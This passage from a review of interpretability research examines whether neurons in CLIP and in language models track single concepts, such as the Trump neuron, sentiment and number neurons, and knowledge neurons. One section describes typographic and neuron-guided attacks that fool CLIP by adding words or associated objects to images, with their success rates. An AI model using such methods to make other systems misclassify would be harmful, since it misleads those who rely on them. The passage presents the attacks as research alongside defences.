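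*CoE* (2025) measured the convolutional CLIP as more polysemantic than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The paper suggests that this is partly because the test images came from ImageNet, which differs from CLIP's training data.

### The Donald Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues looked beyond the images that most activated each neuron for a few neurons, including one for Donald Trump. They divided the Trump neuron's range of activations into bands of equal width, drew a fixed number of images from each band, and had a person sort about 650 images into categories without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump. Activations that high would practically never occur if they followed a bell curve, but CLIP's neurons produce extreme values far more often.

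The Trump neuron responds to his slogans and campaign hats as well as pictures of him. It also responds, more weakly, to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. To compare its responses to individuals, the researchers searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and kept only those that showed the face clearly. They describe the neuron as responding to a range of associated people, and most strongly to Trump.

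The most negative values came from images of Martin Luther King, rainbow flags, the video game *Fortnite* and musicians such as Eminem. The labelled sample contained only four images related to black or gay rights, so the researchers searched for both terms and tested the first ten images for each. These gave values of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations. The neuron's activation function turns negative values into zero, so later layers don't receive them.

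The 90% figure is precision at a very high threshold. Precision is probably lower at a threshold that includes weaker activations, which are much more common. We can't tell how much lower from equal samples of each activation band, because they don't show how common each band is. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that their plot shows precision, not recall. Any pictures of Trump that barely activate the neuron would be hard to find among the huge number of other pictures with activations near zero.

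Their study of another neuron, associated with East Africa, shows how much weaker responses can differ from the strongest ones. They labelled more than 400 images and found that the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, while medium activations came mostly from images related to people's ethnicity.

### Why Goh and colleagues rejected the grandmother label

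They gave the neurons' associations as the main reason. Typical examples are the Trump neuron's response to Pence and a Barack Obama neuron's response to Michelle Obama. They thought the neurons were more like topics than individuals, and worried that even the term "concept neuron" would encourage people to read too much into them. The Trump neuron is still a concept neuron in the narrow sense that its strongest activations mostly have one cause.

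Some of the associations are offensive. In its summary of the work, OpenAI describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

Bowers could reply that his theory of grandmother cells allows weaker responses to similar things, so the Trump neuron could still be a grandmother cell despite responding to Pence. This reply is partly convincing, because a high enough threshold does separate Trump from nearly everything else. But Pence doesn't look much like Trump, and their connection is political. Goh and colleagues also report that the neuron's weaker response to Pence helps represent him, so CLIP uses the neuron for more than one person. The neuron is more like a concept cell, such as the Aniston cell that also responded to Lisa Kudrow.

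Another reason is that most people CLIP recognises have no specific neuron. CLIP represents each of them with a combination of neurons, often ones for related subjects. Who gets a neuron seems to depend on chance, how often the person appears in the data and how strongly people react to them. Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model the researchers examined. The data was from 2019, and they suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron.

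The layer simply doesn't have enough neurons to give one to everybody. It has about 2,560, and Goh and colleagues estimate that around 4% of them respond mainly to geographic regions. That leaves roughly 100 neurons for all the countries, cities and neighbourhoods in the world. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often tell that their own photographs were from San Francisco, and sometimes even identified the neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron and didn't find one. Nor did the city seem to break down into simpler neurons such as "California" and "city". They think a direction, or some more complicated pattern, carries the information. (A later section explains why a network might spread features over several neurons.)

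CLIP's neurons are useful in small groups. Goh and colleagues trained a classifier that used an average of three neurons for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The right class was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. They also found that CLIP represents many emotions by combining a few neurons, such as "success" and "grumpy" for jealousy, or "relaxed" and "grumpy" for boredom. Combining neurons in this way is closer to a sparse code than to a localist one.

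Some neurons combine concepts that only look or sound alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined" and suggest they may be left over from early in training, when the network couldn't yet tell the words apart, but they haven't ruled out coincidence.

### Fooling CLIP with written words

If a neuron responds both to an object and to its written name, writing the name on a picture of something else might make CLIP misclassify the picture. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. When they printed "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7% and "chihuahua" 1.5%. Handwritten labels on real objects often fool CLIP too.

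They measured how often such attacks succeed on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if it made the target the most likely class, not counting pictures that CLIP already assigned to the target. The table gives results for a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations.

| Text added | Target class | How the researchers found the attack | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
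| "trash" | Waste container | From a neuron's responses | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | By trying class names | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | From a neuron's responses | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | From a neuron's responses | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The three attacks that came from neurons are a kind of causal test. For example, the researchers saw that the neuron for piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, and predicted that adding dollar signs to images of other things would make CLIP classify them as piggy banks. This happened about a third of the time, far more often than expected by chance.

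The test can't isolate one neuron, however, because adding text to a picture changes many activations. The "shark" attack, which the researchers found without looking at neurons, did better than two of the attacks designed from neurons. The attacks are therefore better evidence that CLIP as a whole mixes up words and objects than that a particular neuron is responsible.

Goh and colleagues tested some of the emotion neurons by giving CLIP a blank image and raising the activation of the neuron that seemed to matter most for an emotion. The score for the matching emotion word went up. This shows that the neuron can influence the answer, but not that CLIP needs that neuron to reach it.

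In transformer versions of CLIP, the ability to read seems to depend mainly on attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. *Dyslexify* (2025) trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations and found that information about written words appears abruptly in the second half of the layers. Attention layers added this information, while MLP layers removed or obscured it. The paper defends against typographic attacks by ablating the heads responsible. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also looks for these heads, but without labelled examples. A typographic attack on a transformer CLIP is therefore weak evidence about its MLP neurons.

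### Neurons in transformer versions of CLIP

The picture held only partly in transformers. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied MLP neurons in a 12-layer version of the model. Removing one neuron reveals little about what it does, because many neurons encode the same concept and the others make up for the loss. Each neuron's direct contribution to the output is also negligible, so the researchers calculated its effect on the output through the attention heads of later layers.

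Each neuron's effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images. The researchers tested these effects by replacing those of all the neurons in a layer with their averages. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept each neuron's effect on the images where it was largest, but fell significantly when they replaced the effects only on those images. The neurons were still not monosemantic, even though each mattered for so few images. For example, one neuron pushed CLIP's output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", and its top images included cars and boats.

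Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron as a weighted sum of up to 128 texts, which tends to produce several descriptions even for a neuron with one theme. One neuron's words, for example, included "snowy", "frost" and "advent". The mixed top images are better evidence of polysemanticity than these descriptions. The researchers also drew their texts from common English words and descriptions of ImageNet classes, which mention few specific people, so they could easily have missed a neuron like the Trump neuron.

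They tested the mixtures by using them to fool CLIP. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they found words that the relevant neurons wrongly linked to "deer", and had an image generator draw dogs together with those things. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 such pictures as deer, compared with 0.3 when they chose the neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, the figure was between 5.3 and 8.0. Unlike typographic attacks, these attacks don't depend on CLIP's ability to read, because they exploit links between visible things.

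*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a much starker result for a larger transformer CLIP. Each unit's score measures how similar the images that activate it are, with 1 meaning identical. In every layer tested, the best original unit scored 0.01, while the best units of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers scored between 0.57 and 1.00. When people judged which of two sets of images looked more focused on one thing, they agreed with the score 79% of the time.

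This comparison gives little evidence about neurons like those Goh and colleagues studied, because the original units were positions in the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each token, not MLP neurons. The score also relies on another image network to measure similarity, and *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) found that the score depends strongly on which network is used.

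Other studies found selective neurons. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports that some MLP neurons in a large transformer-based CLIP model respond consistently to a single visual feature in pictures of simple shapes. Such pictures can't show what else would activate those neurons. According to *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), Ghiasi and colleagues (2022) found CLIP features that respond to death or to music across images that don't look alike. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found CLIP neurons that respond both to a colour and to its written name. These neurons were in shallower layers than the multimodal neurons of earlier studies, probably because colour is a simpler property than a person's identity.

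Even in the convolutional version of CLIP, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) split each neuron's contribution among the attention heads that read from it, and found that a single neuron-head pair could still respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse CLIP* changed the training so that only a few units are active for each input. These units were easier to interpret, and the model performed about as well. This suggests that matching pictures to captions doesn't require units as hard to interpret as those of ordinary CLIP.

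## Which single-concept neurons have been found in language models?

Researchers have found neurons in language models that track the language of a text, the tone of a review, whether a subject is singular or plural, and particular words and letters. Several do well on one or two of the four claims about grandmother cells (recall, precision, causal role and uniqueness), but nobody has shown that any neuron meets all four. Most track a property of the text, such as being in French, rather than a particular person or thing the text is about.

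### Neurons for quotation marks and line length

Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read a text step by step and carry their activations forward. In a common type, the LSTM, each neuron also has a stored value c, which the network updates at every step:

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

Here g is a candidate value based on the latest input, and f and i are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates for each input. When f is 1 and i is 0, the stored value stays the same, so a single neuron can hold a piece of information over a long stretch of text.

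Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, found neurons that each track a single feature of the text. They trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured each character by a neuron's stored value. One neuron's value started high on every line and fell with each character until the line ended. Other neurons switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement. The quotation neuron stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training could not directly pick up dependencies longer than 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such neurons develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

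The coloured passages are convincing examples, because anyone can see where a quotation starts and ends. But Karpathy and colleagues did not count missed quotations or false alarms, or switch the neurons off to see what the network could no longer do.

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually the next character. When they then trained a simple classifier on the network's activations to separate positive from negative reviews, they noticed that a single neuron corresponded to sentiment.

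They tested it on film reviews from the website IMDB. A threshold on this one neuron classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. Half of the test reviews are positive, so the neuron's recall and precision must both be at least about 85%. Both are much higher than for the hidden neurons that Gale and colleagues tested in image classifiers, but high precision is easier to reach here because positive reviews were far more common in this test than any one class was in theirs. The test also contained only reviews, so it can't show what else might activate the neuron.

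To test whether the neuron affects what the network writes, Radford and his co-authors fixed it at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. At 1 the reviews were favourable, and at −1 they were mostly complaints with some positive sentences mixed in, perhaps because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. This shows that the neuron influences the text, but the researchers did not remove it to see whether the network needs it. The small gain from the other 4,095 neurons also doesn't prove that the neuron is unique, because some of them could carry copies of the same information.

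### Two neurons for singular and plural

The best evidence that a language model depends on single neurons comes from grammar. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", so a network that predicts it must store the fact that the subject is singular while processing the plural "cars". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, gave such sentences to an LSTM trained on Wikipedia and checked whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, a test that guessing would pass half the time.

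The researchers set each of the network's 1,300 neurons to zero in turn and repeated the tests. Accuracy on the hardest sentences consistently fell to around chance only when they zeroed neuron 776 or neuron 988. The table shows some of the results; "small" means a loss of less than 10 points.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without neuron 776 | Without neuron 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | small | small |
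| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | small | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | small |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | small |
| Sentences taken from real text | 93.9% | 75.3% | small |

Neuron 776 mattered only for plural subjects and neuron 988 only for singular ones. Each neuron stores the subject's number, then keeps its forget gate (f) high and its input gate (i) low until the verb, so that a noun in between can't overwrite it. A third neuron, 1150, appears to control this storage. Its stored value rises at the subject and drops right after the verb, even when another clause separates them, and its connections to the number neurons' gates are exceptionally strong.

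In short sentences, the network did not need either number neuron because other neurons also carry the information. A classifier trained on the rest of the network could tell whether the subject was singular or plural, but once the second noun appeared, it gave that noun's number instead. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten neurons that behave this way, and removing all ten hurt the network's performance on the easy sentences.

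Lakretz and colleagues called neurons 776 and 988 "grandmother" cells, meaning cells, or sets of cells, that code for specific information in a non-distributed way. They used the term for the sentiment neuron too. Neurons 776 and 988 both have a causal role, and each is the only neuron in this network that does its job over long distances. It is less certain how specific they are, because the tests mostly used artificial sentences built from small sets of words, which can't rule out other functions. "Plural" also applies to an enormous number of subjects, so neither neuron is a grandmother neuron in the strict sense.

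Evidence from transformers is weaker. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a set of neurons chosen for their role in grammar lowered accuracy by only about 3%. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons in three transformers. Removing the "plural" features made the models produce singular verbs, but removing the "singular" features had less effect. The models therefore seem to mark plurals and treat the singular as the default, whereas the LSTM had a neuron for each.

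### Searching a transformer with sparse probes

A probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations, like those that Agrawal and colleagues trained on image filters. A sparse probe may use at most k neurons:

probability of the feature = σ(b + w₁a₁ + … + wₖaₖ),

where the a's are the activations of the chosen neurons, the w's and b are learned, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If a probe with k = 1 does as well as one with k = 100, a single neuron carries most of the information the probe can use. There are too many combinations of neurons to try them all, so researchers first discard neurons whose average activation differs little with and without the feature.

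In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained such probes for more than 100 features on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, two-word expressions, and facts about people, such as occupation. The researchers judged each probe by its F1 score on new text.

The clearest single-concept neurons responded to the kind of text the model was reading. One was active on French, another on code in the programming language Go, and another on documents from the US patent office. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the French neuron at every token, which ruled out that it responded only to French nouns. It also responded to French names in other languages, so the concept may be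 closer to "French things" than to "text in French".

Removing one of these neurons made the model worse at predicting text in the neuron's own category and had almost no effect on other text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the prediction error on French passages by an average of 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, it raised the error by only 0.2%. The neurons play a causal role in both models, but the large model hardly depends on any one of them to handle French.

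Gurnee and colleagues consider these neurons monosemantic but stress that this is extremely hard to prove, since a neuron could also respond to something too rare to show up in a sample. For example, another of their neurons detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 on a set of titles and randomly chosen other tokens, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest came from section headings, which are so rare that random sampling had mostly missed them.

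The early layers looked quite different. The researchers searched for neurons that respond to expressions such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations, and found many that seemed almost perfect. On a wider range of text, these neurons turned out to be polysemantic, also responding to a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. Three of them in one layer formed a sparse code for "social security". Their other triggers differed, so the sum of their activations was high only for "social security", which it separated almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested.

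On average, probes needed fewer neurons per feature in larger models, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a single neuron as models grew, while parts of speech and two-word expressions hardly changed. Some simple features, such as a word being in capitals, can need more neurons in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one general neuron with several more specific ones, for cases such as abbreviations and shouting, so a probe for the general feature would need more neurons.

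### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Probes find only the concepts researchers choose to test. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, instead looked for neurons that appear in several separately trained models, on the theory that these are more likely to mean something. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of the same model, trained on the same data from different random starting points. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most. They then subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the other copy's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the other copies, was above 0.5.

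In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the 0.5 threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. These shares also don't estimate how many neurons track one concept, because a neuron could track a concept in one copy of a model while another copy spreads that concept over several neurons. Surveys of whole models address that question more directly.

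Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. The most common type was active for a particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had neurons that responded most to the letter on its own and less to words beginning with it. Other neurons depended on whether the previous token contained a comma, on the position in the text, or on grammar, such as negation. Some responded to topics, including medicine and places in Canada or Japan. A few were easier to understand by their effects, such as one that makes the model more likely to predict a number between 1700 and 2050, probably a year.

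Several universal neurons often respond to the same thing. There were 105 for the start of a text, and many words had several neurons that looked like near duplicates, though few pairs had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues think the apparent duplicates may combine into a more reliable estimate, or may share a common trigger while each also responds to different rare ones. In the second case, the neurons would be polysemantic, but the strongest evidence for them would not show it.

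Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five copies of GPT-2 small through training. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint still were at the next. Switching off all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while switching off all the others reportedly changed them very little. The second result is surprising, because the others make up about 95% of the neurons, and it deserves an independent check. Switching off hundreds of neurons at once also can't show what any one of them does.

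### Knowledge neurons

The neurons that come closest to storing a particular thing are the "knowledge neurons" of Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To find the MLP neurons responsible for "Dublin", they gave each neuron a score:

score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα,

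where w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its rate of change. They kept neurons that scored highly across most wordings of the same fact, and found an average of 4.13 per fact, out of 36,864 in the model.

The number of neurons found per fact partly reflects the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their cutoff until the average for each type of fact fell between two and five. Their main causal result, that setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, is also less informative than it looks. They had selected the neurons for this effect, because the integral they used to score each neuron equals P(w) − P(0), the exact drop in probability when that neuron is set to zero.

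Dai and colleagues found that two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none. On new text from the web, the neurons for Ireland's capital were much more active when a passage mentioned both Ireland and Dublin than when it mentioned only Ireland. When the researchers edited the weights of about four neurons to change a fact, the new answer became the model's first choice 34.4% of the time. This never happened when they edited random neurons.

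Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. It picked out one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, including words not used to find it. It did the same to "scattered", which isn't a plural word but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. Suppression rarely changed the model's answer, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. By comparison, removing one neuron from the LSTM cut accuracy on some sentences from 92% to 48%.

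Niu and colleagues call the idea that these neurons store facts "at best, an oversimplification", and the evidence supports this. Knowledge neurons have some causal role, but a few of them together usually don't determine the answer, and those shared between capitals are evidently not specific to Dublin. The critique is weaker against the more modest claim, supported by the editing results, that a few neurons contribute more than others to recalling a fact.

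### Neurons for particular languages

Many researchers have looked in larger models for neurons like the French one, usually for sets of hundreds or thousands. In 2024, Tang and colleagues introduced a popular method that measures how often a neuron is active in each language and calculates the entropy of those frequencies. A neuron active only in French has an entropy of zero, and one equally active in every language has the highest possible entropy. According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), Tang and colleagues found that switching off the low-entropy neurons for a language made the model worse at that language.

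The method works badly for programming languages. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, used it to find neurons for five programming languages in Llama-3.1-8B, then had the model write programs with each set switched off. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Neurons switched off | Java | Python | JavaScript |
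|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| 1,693 "Java" neurons | 51.5% | 47.8% | 49.5% |
| 2,752 "Python" neurons | 39.4% | 42.8% | 26.0% |
| 1,994 "JavaScript" neurons | 44.4% | 41.4% | 47.1% |

Switching off the Java neurons slightly improved the model's Java, and switching off the Python neurons hurt JavaScript much more than Python. The benchmark has 164 problems per language, so a two-point difference is only about three problems, but the drop in JavaScript performance is too large to dismiss for that reason. Yin and colleagues got better results with a score that multiplies a neuron's activation by how strongly the model's error depends on it. Removing the neurons it selected, fewer than 0.7% of all neurons, sharply reduced performance in the chosen language and had little effect on the others.

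A neuron's activity in one language is weak evidence that the model needs it for that language. *CRANE* (2026) therefore defines language-specific neurons by how much more removing them harms one language than others. This approach gives uneven results. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models. Removing neurons selected for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all of them, but removing neurons selected for English clearly hurt English more in only five. The results also changed with the measure used to select neurons.

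Some of these neurons may track an alphabet or spelling instead of a language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that removing neurons did the most damage when they had been identified in both normal and shuffled text. Removing these neurons from a small Llama model disrupted its Hindi spelling. Removing neurons identified only in normal text did less damage, and even made the model slightly better at predicting English and French.

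### What kinds of concept get a neuron?

The single-concept neurons with the strongest evidence track features that help a model predict many of the words that follow. Knowing that a text is in French, or that a review is a complaint, is useful at every token. Gurnee and colleagues suggested in 2023 that such features are important enough to get a whole neuron each, which keeps other features from interfering. Radford and his co-authors similarly thought that their network learned sentiment so precisely because tone is so important in reviews, and they did not expect a model trained on novels to do the same.

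Each two-word expression is rare, and only one can end at any given token, so several can share a set of neurons with little confusion. This fits the finding that they are spread over polysemantic neurons. Many single words, by contrast, have their own neurons in the first two layers. But these neurons don't meet the "however presented" part of the grandmother-cell definition, because they wouldn't respond to a description of what the word refers to. Some respond to a word only in certain positions or with certain capitalisation.

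None of these studies found a neuron for one particular person. The closest were neurons for properties that many people share, such as being female or still alive, and neurons for a sport, which responded to its athletes' names and to other words about it. This may partly reflect what researchers looked for, since it is much easier to label text by language or part of speech than to label every way a text can refer to someone. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues similarly expected that their automatic tests had missed many interpretable neurons for topics.

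## What do most neurons in a language model respond to?

Most neurons in a language model seem to respond to several kinds of text, and a short description usually predicts their activations poorly. Researchers found the neurons for French text and patent documents by searching for clear cases, so those neurons can't show what a typical neuron does. To study typical neurons, researchers have sampled neurons at random or tried to describe every neuron in a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the usual view that neurons are often polysemantic. The evidence mostly supports this, but the measured results depend heavily on how researchers describe a neuron and score the description.

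### Several patterns per neuron

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) randomly sampled 160 MLP neurons, ten from each layer of a 16-layer language model. They ran every sentence of the training text through the model and, for each neuron, kept the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25.

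Annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the texts fitted some pattern, or 16 to 20 of the 25 texts for each neuron. If the patterns didn't overlap, each would cover only about five texts.

The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron can include patterns that are related to each other. For example, one neuron in the sixth layer responded to military texts that ended in "base" or "bases", words that naturally fit the topic. Only one student looked at each neuron, so the count also depends on how finely that student divided the texts.

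In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16 more of them concerned meaning, such as texts about television shows. Geva and colleagues checked this on another 1,600 neurons by deleting a word from the texts that activated them most. Deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers, which is consistent with those neurons depending less on one particular word. *N2G* (2023), which describes neurons automatically by the word patterns that activate them, found a similar trend in a six-layer model. Its descriptions fitted early neurons well but generally had lower precision and recall in deeper layers.

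The top 25 texts are also a tiny fraction of the texts that activate a neuron. Geva and colleagues found that a typical text activates 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer, so the average neuron must be active on 10% to 50% of texts. They also found that in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it. The layer's prediction usually comes from adding up hundreds of small contributions.

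### One neuron, a different concept in each dataset

A neuron's top examples can suggest a clear concept that disappears when researchers use different text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT's last layer computes 768 numbers for a marker at the start of each sentence, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. These numbers are not MLP neurons, so the result may not apply to MLP neurons to the same degree.

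On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of a song. On one set of Wikipedia text, it responded most to sentences that described historical events and began with a date. On the novels, it responded most to sentences about someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have reached a clear but wrong conclusion about what the neuron responds to.

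Two people looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the researchers had picked the sentences at random. The table shows how often they found one.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest value along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
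| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

On average, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, as Szegedy and colleagues had found in image networks. In both cases, this is probably because the inputs furthest along a direction are often close neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation in BERT and found that when people saw a pattern in a neuron's top sentences, those sentences were more similar to each other, as close neighbours are.

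This explains why there is a pattern. The pattern changes between collections because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, and a simple classifier could tell the four apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore depend on which collection the researcher uses.

A few unusual sentences can also dominate the top examples. Among the Quora questions, the 1% most unlike the others filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top tens. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out these sentences, so they are not its main cause. People's readiness to see patterns also contributes, since one annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

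Some neurons do follow a word or concept across different kinds of text, but the examples that activate them most are a poor way to find it. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in each of four text collections, and for 1.9% in all four. If the trends in the four collections were unrelated, about 0.5% of pairs would show one in all four.

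### Describing every neuron in GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 sees five excerpts of 64 tokens that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "words related to movement".
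2. A second copy of GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some other text. It simulates the neuron by predicting an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
3. A program compares the simulated activations with the real ones.

The score is the correlation

score = Σ(s − s̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²),

where the s's are the simulated activations, the a's are the real ones, and s̄ and ā are their averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. Correlation ignores the overall scale, so it doesn't matter that the simulator uses a scale of 0 to 10.

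Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 3 on five tokens, with the 6 on "Wednesday" and the 3 on "Thursday". If GPT-4 explains it as a neuron for the word "Wednesday", the simulated activations might be 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.875, although the explanation misses "Thursday".

Even by this forgiving measure, most explanations scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151, and in most layers scores were most often close to 0. An explanation with a correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and called most of them "not very interesting".

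Scores were lower in deeper layers. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that they also fell sharply for larger models. This could be because larger models have more complicated neurons, or because their neurons respond to subtler features that GPT-4 fails to recognise. The finding that larger models track programming languages with fewer neurons suggests the opposite, but it concerns a few chosen features, not typical neurons.

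The score measures only whether an explanation predicts when a neuron is active. Bills and colleagues also proposed a causal version, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its average).

A score of 1 means the simulated neuron perfectly replaces the real one. This score takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

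### False alarms, misses and causal effect

Even the best explanations were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 were less than 0.6% of the model's neurons. For each sampled neuron, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the explanation.

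On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the strings that fitted its explanation (recall), and only 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the explanation (precision). Huang and colleagues swap these terms because they treat the explanation as the predictor. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

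The test is strict because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. Bills and colleagues wanted their explanations to account mainly for strong activations, and precision would probably be higher if only those counted. But the strict threshold doesn't explain the misses, since a neuron that doesn't respond at all to "Thursday" isn't tracking the days of the week.

Huang and colleagues describe how an inaccurate explanation of a neuron can still score above 0.8. Bills and colleagues scored each explanation on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. When a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation says "2000 and 2001", the mistake shows up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5%.

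Groups of neurons predicted a concept better than single neurons did, but choosing the group by its neurons' explanations helped only slightly. A probe that used 16 neurons with similar explanations reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

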